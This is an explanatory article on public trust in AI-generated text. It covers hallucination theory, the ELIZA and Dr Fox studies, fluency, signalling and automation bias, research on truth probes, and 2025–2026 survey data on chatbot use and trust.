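# Public trust in AI-generated content and the gap between looking competent and being competent

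## What it means for work to look competent

AI systems such as ChatGPT write essays, computer code, legal memos and medical advice for people who often have no way to check the work. Researchers studying public trust in AI-generated content examine how people judge this work and how closely those judgments match its quality. They also examine how relying on it affects people's own skills.

Suppose a man with back pain and no medical training takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. He asks two chatbots whether he can also take ibuprofen. One answer is that he shouldn't, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and that he could ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. The other answer is that the combination is fine if he takes the tablets with food, since warfarin acts on clotting and ibuprofen on inflammation. This second answer is wrong, and following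 it could put him in hospital. Both answers are three tidy paragraphs long, with a calm tone and the right vocabulary.

Apparent competence is how skilled a piece of work seems to the person judging it. Much of it comes from fluency, which is how smoothly a text reads, in its grammar, organisation and confident tone, whether or not it is right. Actual competence is how well the work does under a check that does not depend on its appearance, such as an expert's audit, a test or a formal proof. To this man, the warning and the reassurance seem about equally competent, but a pharmacist would tell them apart in seconds. The difference between apparent and actual competence is central to experiments in which people rate medical advice.

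Trust is a stated or felt belief that a source is reliable, while reliance is acting on the source's output, whatever the person says about trusting it. People can easily do either without the other. The man might tell a pollster that he doesn't trust chatbots, then take the ibuprofen that evening because the pharmacy is shut. Or he might think highly of chatbots and still ring the pharmacist. Acting on the reassurance when he could have rejected it or waited is overreliance, which survey questions about trust won't detect.

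Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and discrimination is the ability to tell correct output from incorrect output. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of putting 60% confidence on every answer and being right 60% of the time, which makes calibration perfect but discrimination zero. Similarly, the man with the sore back could give each chatbot's answer a 50% chance of being right. Since one of the two is right, he would be perfectly calibrated but still not know whether to take the tablet. If he gave the warning 95% and the reassurance 85%, he would be badly overconfident, but he would at least prefer the correct answer.

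### How a language model produces text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. It adds a likely one to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of writing and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that this writing provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

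Fluency is therefore easier for models to learn than arbitrary facts. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts don't follow such patterns. OpenAI compares learning them to training a program to label photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. However advanced the program is, it can't learn to do this because the photographs don't contain the birthdays.

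A model that doesn't know a date can still produce one that looks like any other. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were in the requested day-and-month format, but all were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

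Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and sort them. A language model can do the sorting if one counts as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The bound then ties the errors in what the model writes to the errors it makes in sorting:

*errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration*

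For birthdays the subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining tends to keep down miscalibration (here, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text). If a date never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess when sorting, so its error rate is near one half and the bound on errors in writing is near one. A related result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

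These errors come from fitting a model to a body of language in which nothing distinguishes some true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues reject "autocomplete" as the explanation, since people also produce one word at a time and the proof does not depend on word-by-word prediction. According to the survey of earlier work in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can be more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or sources word it inconsistently.

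Developers train models further after pretraining, and could in principle teach them to decline questions when they are unsure. OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage this. A test that awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" encourages guessing, even at someone's birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave about three wrong answers for every right one. The comparison also shows that the technology doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

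A language model's internal probabilities carry some information about which of its answers are wrong. Researchers can use them to compute a confidence score for each answer, then measure how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Chance would give 50%, and perfect discrimination 100%. Yona and colleagues find that published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 70% and 85%, which is far below what a careful reader would want. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model at 71%, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Still, these results make it seem too strong to conclude that a model cannot represent truth in the first place, as Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, does in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He compares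 language models to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports and never touched a body, which is a good image for fluent text.

Readers of ordinary chatbot prose don't see the model's internal scores for how likely its answers are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the questions, overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the internal scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, so the size of these effects may have changed.

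### ELIZA

People read understanding into machine text long before such models existed. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, the first chatbot according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) describes a simple program that scans a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and reassembles the pieces by rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matches "you" and "me", drops the opening words and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It copies the verb unchanged, so almost any other verb would have worked. When it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

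Weizenbaum gave his program ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stresses that the patient supplies this assumption, as well as any knowledge and insight the patient then credits to the therapist. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in how easily the program kept up an "illusion of understanding", because people were already basing important decisions on computer output.

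Weizenbaum also proposed a test of understanding that does not depend on appearance. He wrote that the crucial test is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA would have failed because it discarded nearly everything typed into it.

This evidence about audiences is anecdotal. Weizenbaum does not report how many subjects there were, and he himself asks what experimental design would make the observation rigorous. The program also had almost no actual competence, so it is hard to generalize from it to systems that are often right.

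### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Fox, an expert, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The lecture consisted of double talk, invented words and contradictions, delivered with jokes and great warmth. The 55 listeners, in three groups, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and educational administrators. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect’* (Kurtz, 2014) recounts that they rated him very favourably and that nine of them said they had read his publications. Naftulin and his colleagues concluded that students' satisfaction "may represent little more than the illusion of having learned".

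Their study could not support that. The questionnaire asked whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, whether he used enough examples and whether he put his material across in an interesting way. An honest listener could say yes to all of these about a lecture that made no sense. Nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture, as a reader of the original paper complains in the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*. One listener did write that Dr Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together, which sounds like a polite way of saying the lecture was hard to follow. Within a year, Ware himself conceded the problem in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974), which notes that the listeners neither rated their own learning nor took a test, so nobody can know whether an illusion occurred.

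Ware and Williams then ran a better experiment. The same actor recorded a lively and a flat version of three lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which contained 26, 14 and 4 substantive teaching points. Each of 207 university students watched one of the six recordings, rated it and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
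| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the 26-point lecture clearly higher than the 14-point one. When it was lively, their ratings did not differ reliably between the 26-point and 4-point lectures, although test scores were lower after the 4-point one. This is the loss of discrimination defined above, with test scores as the independent check. With about 35 students to a group, however, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. The lively delivery also raised test scores, either because students learned more or because they tried harder on the test. Its effect was therefore not only to mislead, and a well-organised AI answer may likewise be easier to learn from than a clumsy one.

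Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students. Every sample rated it favourably, even when the researchers dropped the introduction of Dr Fox as a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, or showed the film to a class that had studied game theory. Peer and Babad also asked whether the students had learned anything, which the original study had not done, and almost all said that they had learned nothing. Popular retellings, such as Berkun's in *Discovered*, still describe most of the original audience as fooled into thinking that they had learned something. Perhaps some of them were, since professionals listening to an apparent authority may differ from students watching an old film. But a high rating for a performance is weak evidence that anyone believed its content.

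Kurtz reports that the researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the study. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the study without seeing the lecture, and changed his mind about it when he did.

### Who counts as a credulous audience

One way to put the worry about AI-generated work is that it looks competent to a credulous audience. Credulity here is better understood as the position of anyone who must judge work they cannot check, rather than as gullibility. Dr Fox's listeners were educated professionals, and Babad was a specialist in education research. The pharmacist can check an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, but she is a lay reader when she reads a chatbot's draft of a commercial lease.

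The ability to check work is a matter of degree. Someone who cannot read a program's code may still be able to run the program and see whether the totals add up. Time matters too, because an expert with two minutes to review forty pages can't check them much better than a novice can. Yona and colleagues point out that as AI output grows more sophisticated, users find it harder to verify on their own. As a result, more people are unable to check the work properly, and more often.

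By late 2026 AI models do some work at expert level, in mathematics and programming among other fields. Distrusting all of their work would serve most readers well enough if it were reliably poor, but now a man who ignores every chatbot also ignores the correct warning about warfarin. He can't safely believe every answer either, so he needs to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model gives sound advice 95 times in 100 and he believes each answer with 95% confidence, he is perfectly calibrated but will still follow the five bad answers.

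## Theories of why polished work is taken for expert work

Psychologists and economists were explaining why polished work is persuasive long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers have borrowed three of their explanations: processing fluency, costly signalling and automation bias. Each gives a different reason why the man on warfarin might take the ibuprofen. If processing fluency is the cause, the reassuring answer may feel true to him because it is so easy to read. If it is costly signalling, he may reasonably infer that whoever writes like a doctor has probably trained as one. If it is automation bias, he may have stopped checking once a machine gave him an answer. All three could be true at once, but they predict different things about when he would resist the advice.

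### Processing fluency and illusory truth

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. Smooth writing produces it, and so do things unrelated to the quality of the writing. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists readable handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, which is the usual explanation of the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more if they have met it before. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic 1977 demonstration. Participants rated forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false. In a later session they rated twenty of these again, mixed with twenty new ones, and judged the repeats more probably true.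 In a 1992 experiment, researchers told participants that every statement read in a particular voice, such as the male one, was false. Participants later judged those statements true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because the statements still felt familiar after the warning had been forgotten.

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reasoned in 1999 that if ease of processing makes statements seem true, sources of ease other than repetition should work as well. For *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, they showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements in red or blue, which stood out, true more often than statements in green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, roughly a quarter of the usual effect of repetition, but it came from the colour of the letters, which is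 no evidence about geography. In a 2009 review of this literature, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that ease affects judgment in much the same way whatever its source.

On this account, readers believe a well-organised AI answer slightly more because it is easy to read, whether or not it is right. The experiments don't support extending the account much further, because they used one-line trivia that most participants couldn't have known, while a lawyer reading a memo in her own field has much more to judge it by.

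Reber and Unkelbach also ask whether people are wrong to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. Suppose that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The chance that an easy statement is true is then the share of true statements among those a person has met. If that share is 90%, and people accept 60% of easy statements (about the rate among 71 students in one experiment), they judge correctly 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which beats guessing. The cue beats guessing whenever more than half of what a person meets is true. But it can do so without helping people tell true statements from false ones, as happens with a chatbot that writes its right and wrong answers equally well.

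People can unlearn the habit of taking easy-to-read statements for true ones. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, some participants trained on statements of known truth where all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. In other experiments, ease had the most effect when it came as a surprise, after a run of harder statements. If that carries over to longer texts, polish should become somewhat less persuasive as readers come to expect it everywhere.

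### Costly signalling

Economists start from the effort and money that polished work used to require. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are but can see their education. Education will distinguish the applicants only if the more productive ones need less effort or money to get it.

In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off taking the wage of 1 without it. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he is better off getting it. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more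 productive therefore proves correct, even if the education taught nobody anything. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result. If a machine cut the cost to almost nothing for everyone, both groups would get the education and the employer could no longer use it to tell them apart.

Articulate prose used to signal ability because producing it took schooling and time. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) treat job applications as this kind of signal and find that employers could learn much less from them once language models arrived.

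Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen its effect, shows how much a reader can lose. The figures in this example are invented. Half of all authors are competent. Without AI, 90% of competent authors write fluently, and so do 30% of incompetent ones. The probability that a fluent text comes from a competent author is:

*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75*

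Then AI raises the 30% to 90%, and the probability falls:

*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.50*

Fluent writing now leaves the chance that the author is competent at 0.50, which is what the reader would have believed before seeing the text. Clumsy writing no longer helps the reader judge the author either. It used to lower the chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.13, and now it also leaves it at 0.50. A reader who still applies the old rule overestimates the chance that the author of a fluent text is competent by 25 percentage points.

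AI does not necessarily make fluency a weaker sign of competence. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show that applicants' access to AI can reduce an evaluator's mistakes as well as increase them, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with non-experts'. Suppose there are equal numbers of competent and incompetent authors. Without AI, only 50% of the competent authors write fluently, perhaps because many are working in a second language, compared with 30% of the incompetent ones. The probability that a fluent text has a competent author is then 63%. If AI raises these shares to 90% and 40%, that probability rises to 69%.

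These calculations also estimate whether the author is competent, not whether the text is correct. An incompetent author with a good model may hand in a correct document. In that case, 0.50 is a fair estimate for deciding whom to hire but too low for deciding whether to believe the document.

According to signalling theory, readers who learn that polish has become easy to produce should stop treating it as evidence of expertise and look for something harder to fake. The fluency account predicts less change, because polished work can feel easy to read whether or not readers know why. Some employers seem to have responded as signalling theory predicts. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that employers on a freelancing platform turned from tailored cover letters to work histories.

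In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine the two theories in what they call the Fluency Trap, in which readers treat fluent text as if it were still hard to produce. They wrote accurate summaries of academic topics and matching fabricated ones, with inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. They asked 81 non-experts to rate how factual the summaries were, from 0 to 10. When readers had only the text, fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 and accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

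This result fits both theories, so it doesn't show which is right. The comparison is also flawed because, in the text-only condition, the accurate summary was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. Readers may just find quantum computing harder to believe than either of those topics.

### Automation bias and the arithmetic of review

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots and students who worked with automated aids. They used the term "automation bias" for relying on an aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. This leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. It also leads to errors of commission, where a person follows the aid without checking it against other information. The man who takes the ibuprofen without ringing the pharmacist makes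 an error of commission. If he had asked a chatbot to check all his medicines and it had not mentioned the clash, his failure to notice it would be an error of omission.

Polish plays little part in the theory of automation complacency. Pilots, for example, rely on a cockpit warning light because it is usually right and they have other things to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on the subject, complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. This theory therefore suggests that a busy expert has little protection, whereas the other two suggest that knowledge gives a reader some. A closely related idea is cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

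Reviewers may also check less carefully as AI improves, because those who rarely find errors have less reason to keep looking. Better AI could therefore leave readers worse off. Some arithmetic, again with invented figures, shows when this would happen.

Suppose 100 documents contain 20 errors, and reviewers catch 12 of them (60%) and miss 8. A better system then produces 100 documents with only 5 errors, but reviewers catch just 1 (20%) and miss 4, because the errors are harder to spot and the reviewers have relaxed. Each error is now twice as likely to be missed, but half as many reach readers. If documents then become so easy to produce that output triples, the 300 documents contain 15 errors. Reviewers catch 3 and miss 12, which is more than the original 8.

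A fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch is therefore not enough to show that readers are worse off. At the original volume, fewer errors would have reached readers even if reviewers had caught none, since there were only 5. The total rose because output tripled. Reviewers would now have to catch 7 of 15 errors, nearly half, to bring the number that get through back to 8. Even then, someone who reads a single document faces half the old risk, while the organisation or public that receives all 300 has more errors to deal with. The example treats all errors as equally bad, which understates the harm from the better system if the errors that remain are the subtle and damaging ones.

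### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of automation bias misses what is new about language models. The concept, they argue, presupposes a system that could in principle deserve trust. They think a language model could not, because it has no means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. They use the word epistemia for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation", so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They compare human judgment with text generation at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. For example, models start from text rather than perception, and they have to produce something even where a person could notice their own doubt and hold back.

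A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns one answer that may omit any disagreement among the sources.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, so counting the wrong answers that people accept can't establish whether it is present. They also call it architectural and "not a psychological quirk", but Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". Experiments on readers could detect a flaw in interpretation, while finding an architectural flaw requires looking inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the strong claim that a model distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, and never true from false.

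In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave four small open models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the numbers that each layer computed at the final full stop. They then fitted a linear probe, a set of weights that turns those numbers into a single score, to separate true statements from false ones, and tested it on new statements. For simple facts, the probe separated true from false almost perfectly.

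In early layers, a probe trained on plain statements systematically labeled true negated statements (such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia") false and false ones true, which suggests it had learned something about the wording. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds correctly. The probes became unreliable when checking a statement required an intermediate step, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

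Other studies of models' internal states are divided. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers fourteen small models, starts from the finding that truth is readable in this linear way, though a single direction doesn't capture all of it. By contrast, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear probes do not find reliable directions for truth, and proposes a method with a third category for statements the model has too little information to settle.

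*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that even a program trained only to predict words can track truth because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and falsehoods near other falsehoods. A model that registers which kind of text it is processing will predict the next words better. If this is right, Quattrociocchi and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from their premise that models learn only patterns in text, because some of those patterns reflect whether statements are true.

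The claim that models can't represent truth looks wrong if taken literally, at least for simple facts. A weaker version is still defensible, because information that a probe can read is not a belief, and nothing guarantees that a model uses it when writing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models are unable not to answer, but the OpenAI model declined about half of its test questions. They regard such expressions of uncertainty as more generated text, with no internal doubt behind them. That may be right, but the refusals still came with far fewer wrong answers.

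Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, raise a different objection, to the way Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare people with models. The comparison sets a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions beside a model without the retrieval tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Cabitza and Colombo attribute much of the gulf between the two to that choice. They accept the warning about plausible text, and they don't think that models understand anything. But they argue that individual people are often badly calibrated too, and that written records, replication and hostile review catch their mistakes. Similarly, a telescope doesn't perceive as an observer does, yet astronomers get knowledge from it because they control how they use it. Cabitza and Colombo would rather ask which task people have handed to the model, and at what point somebody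 checks the result.

What a model represents internally seems to matter less to the man with the bad back than whether a pharmacist sees the answer before he takes the tablet.

### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people must be harder to fool than these accounts suggest. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them, and communication would have broken down. Sperber and colleagues concluded that people must have ways of guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to mislead, as well as whether the message fits what they already know and is well argued. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier goes further and argues that people reject true messages more often than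 they accept false ones.

Research on fluency gives this view some support. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which participants found familiar statements more believable only if they thought that most familiar statements were true. Those who thought the opposite took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. People therefore do not automatically trust such cues, and neither do employers who stop rewarding well-tailored cover letters.

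Vigilance depends on cues about the source, however, and AI text removes many of them. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that AI errors often have no identifiable author or agenda, and suggests that people may challenge them less as a result. Readers then have no author whose motives they could question or whom they would trust less for being wrong. They can learn how reliable a chatbot is on average, but they can't use that to determine whether a particular answer is correct.

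AI text can also lack the hesitation that shows when a person doesn't know a subject well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. *Lost Before Translation*, a 2026 study, tested how readers judged scientific text that had been passed repeatedly from one AI to another. They rated it 0.5 to 1 point more credible than the original on a seven-point scale, even when the original was full of hedges. Readers' stated intentions changed less than their opinion of the text, which Mercier could fairly cite in support of his view.

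Checks on content remain more useful. According to Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American, someone who meets a doubtful headline compares it with known facts, considers the outlet's record, and asks whether the events make sense together. A reader can still apply the first and last of these checks to a chatbot's answer, but they help least when the reader knows little about the subject. The man on warfarin has no prior beliefs about drug interactions that the wrong answer could contradict, and its explanation is coherent. Checking also takes effort. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds and found that they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

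If people are vigilant as Sperber and Mercier describe, they should learn to trust polish less once it becomes easy to produce, provided they find out when it has misled them. Unkelbach's participants knew which of their training statements were false, and employers eventually see how their hires turn out. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. If a chatbot tells a man that he can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and he does so and happens not to bleed, he will conclude that the advice was sound.

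## Surveys of what people trust and what they check

Chatbot users can tell pollsters whether they trust an answer, but they may rarely find out whether it was right. Large surveys in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that AI use was rising quickly even though many people were wary of it. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from comparing different groups of people or answers to different questions.

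### Users and non-users

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report 2026. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, well below the already low 37% who trust most news most of the time.

The 20% averages two very different groups. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they provide, against 17% of those who don't use them. About 10% of people get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. If those are the users in question, the average works out as:

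*0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%*

Most of the people behind the low overall figure are therefore judging chatbots without using them. Use could double to 20% of the population with little change in overall trust. If the new users came to trust chatbots as much as present users do, overall trust would rise only to 22.4%. If they kept their old opinions, overall trust wouldn't rise, and trust among users would fall to about 30%.

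Part of the puzzle remains, since 44% is still a minority of users. Those users are also unusual, because the most intensive followers of news are more likely to use chatbots for it (18%) than people who get news once a day (7%). These intensive followers may be better placed than most to notice a mistake.

The Reuters Institute finds that trust in chatbots and use of them are correlated across both markets and individuals, more closely than for social media. People who trust chatbots may decide to use them, or using them may build trust. Some people may also have stopped after a bad experience and now count as non-users. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

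The number of users also depends on the question. In the last week of August 2026, the Pew Research Center asked US adults how often they get news from "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini", and 3% answered often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Pew's headline figure is the 15% who do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Including those who answered "rarely" would raise it to 35%.

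### AI in general and a particular answer

The Reuters Institute also runs a smaller annual survey about AI itself. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. The following details of the newer survey come from a summary in an online research notebook, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people per country online between 14 August and 28 September 2026. It filled quotas for characteristics such as age and education instead of sampling at random, and the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

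Felix Simon, one of those researchers, describes the main results in an article for Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. The table combines figures from Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*, with those from the earlier editions.

| In the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a standalone AI system | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used AI to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
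| Used AI to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The first and last rows cover the six original countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the 38% in the middle row for all nine countries, so that row may be slightly less comparable.

Attitudes to AI in journalism barely changed over the same three years. In 2026, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The figure was 19% for AI-made news with human oversight, according to fg-zettelkasten, and 67% for news made by people.

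Most people who had used AI trusted its answers. Simon reports that 75% of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who asked for advice and 72% of those who used it for news. The news figure is far above the 44% in the Digital News Report, although the same institute published both in the same year.

Differences between the countries probably don't explain why the nine-country figure is the higher of the two. Most of the nine are rich, and people in rich countries tend to trust AI less. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI systems, against 57% in emerging ones. On that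 pattern, the nine-country figure should have been lower.

The difference between the two questions probably matters more. One is about news from chatbots in general, which may make people think of made-up stories and struggling newspapers. The other is about answers people had looked for and received, most of which were presumably useful or at least caused no obvious problems.

Gillespie and colleagues offer a related explanation for why people use AI despite their worries. Their respondents were more sceptical about whether AI is safe, secure and ethically used than about its technical ability to help. Someone who thinks AI will damage elections can, without contradiction, still ask a chatbot to explain a letter from an insurance company.

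Americans gave similarly mixed answers in a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Center interviewed 1,036 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 29 July and 10 August 2026, with funding from USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data. AP-NORC (2026) reports that 49% had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and AI search results give "reliable and factual" information. 52% expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, and 14% expected the reverse. But 46% thought it would make complicated information easier to understand.

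In the same survey, daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and daily use of AI-powered search rose from 7% to 15%. The overall margin of error is 4.1 percentage points, but it is smaller for percentages this far from 50%, so the rise in chatbot use is probably real. The sample is too small, though, to establish that it "nearly doubled", as AP-NORC puts it.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether trust is falling. AP-NORC found confidence in AI-generated information somewhat higher than in 2024. By contrast, the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, a press release about the KPMG survey, reports that people in 17 countries had become less trusting and more worried since a survey done before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Both could be right, since people may have grown warier when chatbots first appeared and then relaxed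 a little as they got used to them.

Trust also isn't the main reason people give for using AI. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason, and 56% liked being able to converse with the system. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Convenience can explain much of this use, especially when people have a low opinion of the alternatives. In the AP-NORC survey, only 44% of Americans had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies.

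People often see AI text without choosing to, because search companies put AI summaries in their results. A person who distrusts AI sees these summaries as often as anyone else who types the same query. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

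### What people say they check

Across 27 markets in the Digital News Report, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source from AI, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. This looks like evidence that chatbot users don't check the news against its source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* presents it that way by putting the 4% next to the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news.

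The 4% who say they always or often click through is a share of everyone surveyed, but only 9% of people in those markets get news from a chatbot. Dividing 4 by 9 puts the share among those users at about 44%, though because both numbers are rounded, it could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. The press coverage therefore understates the share of users who say they click through by a factor of about ten.

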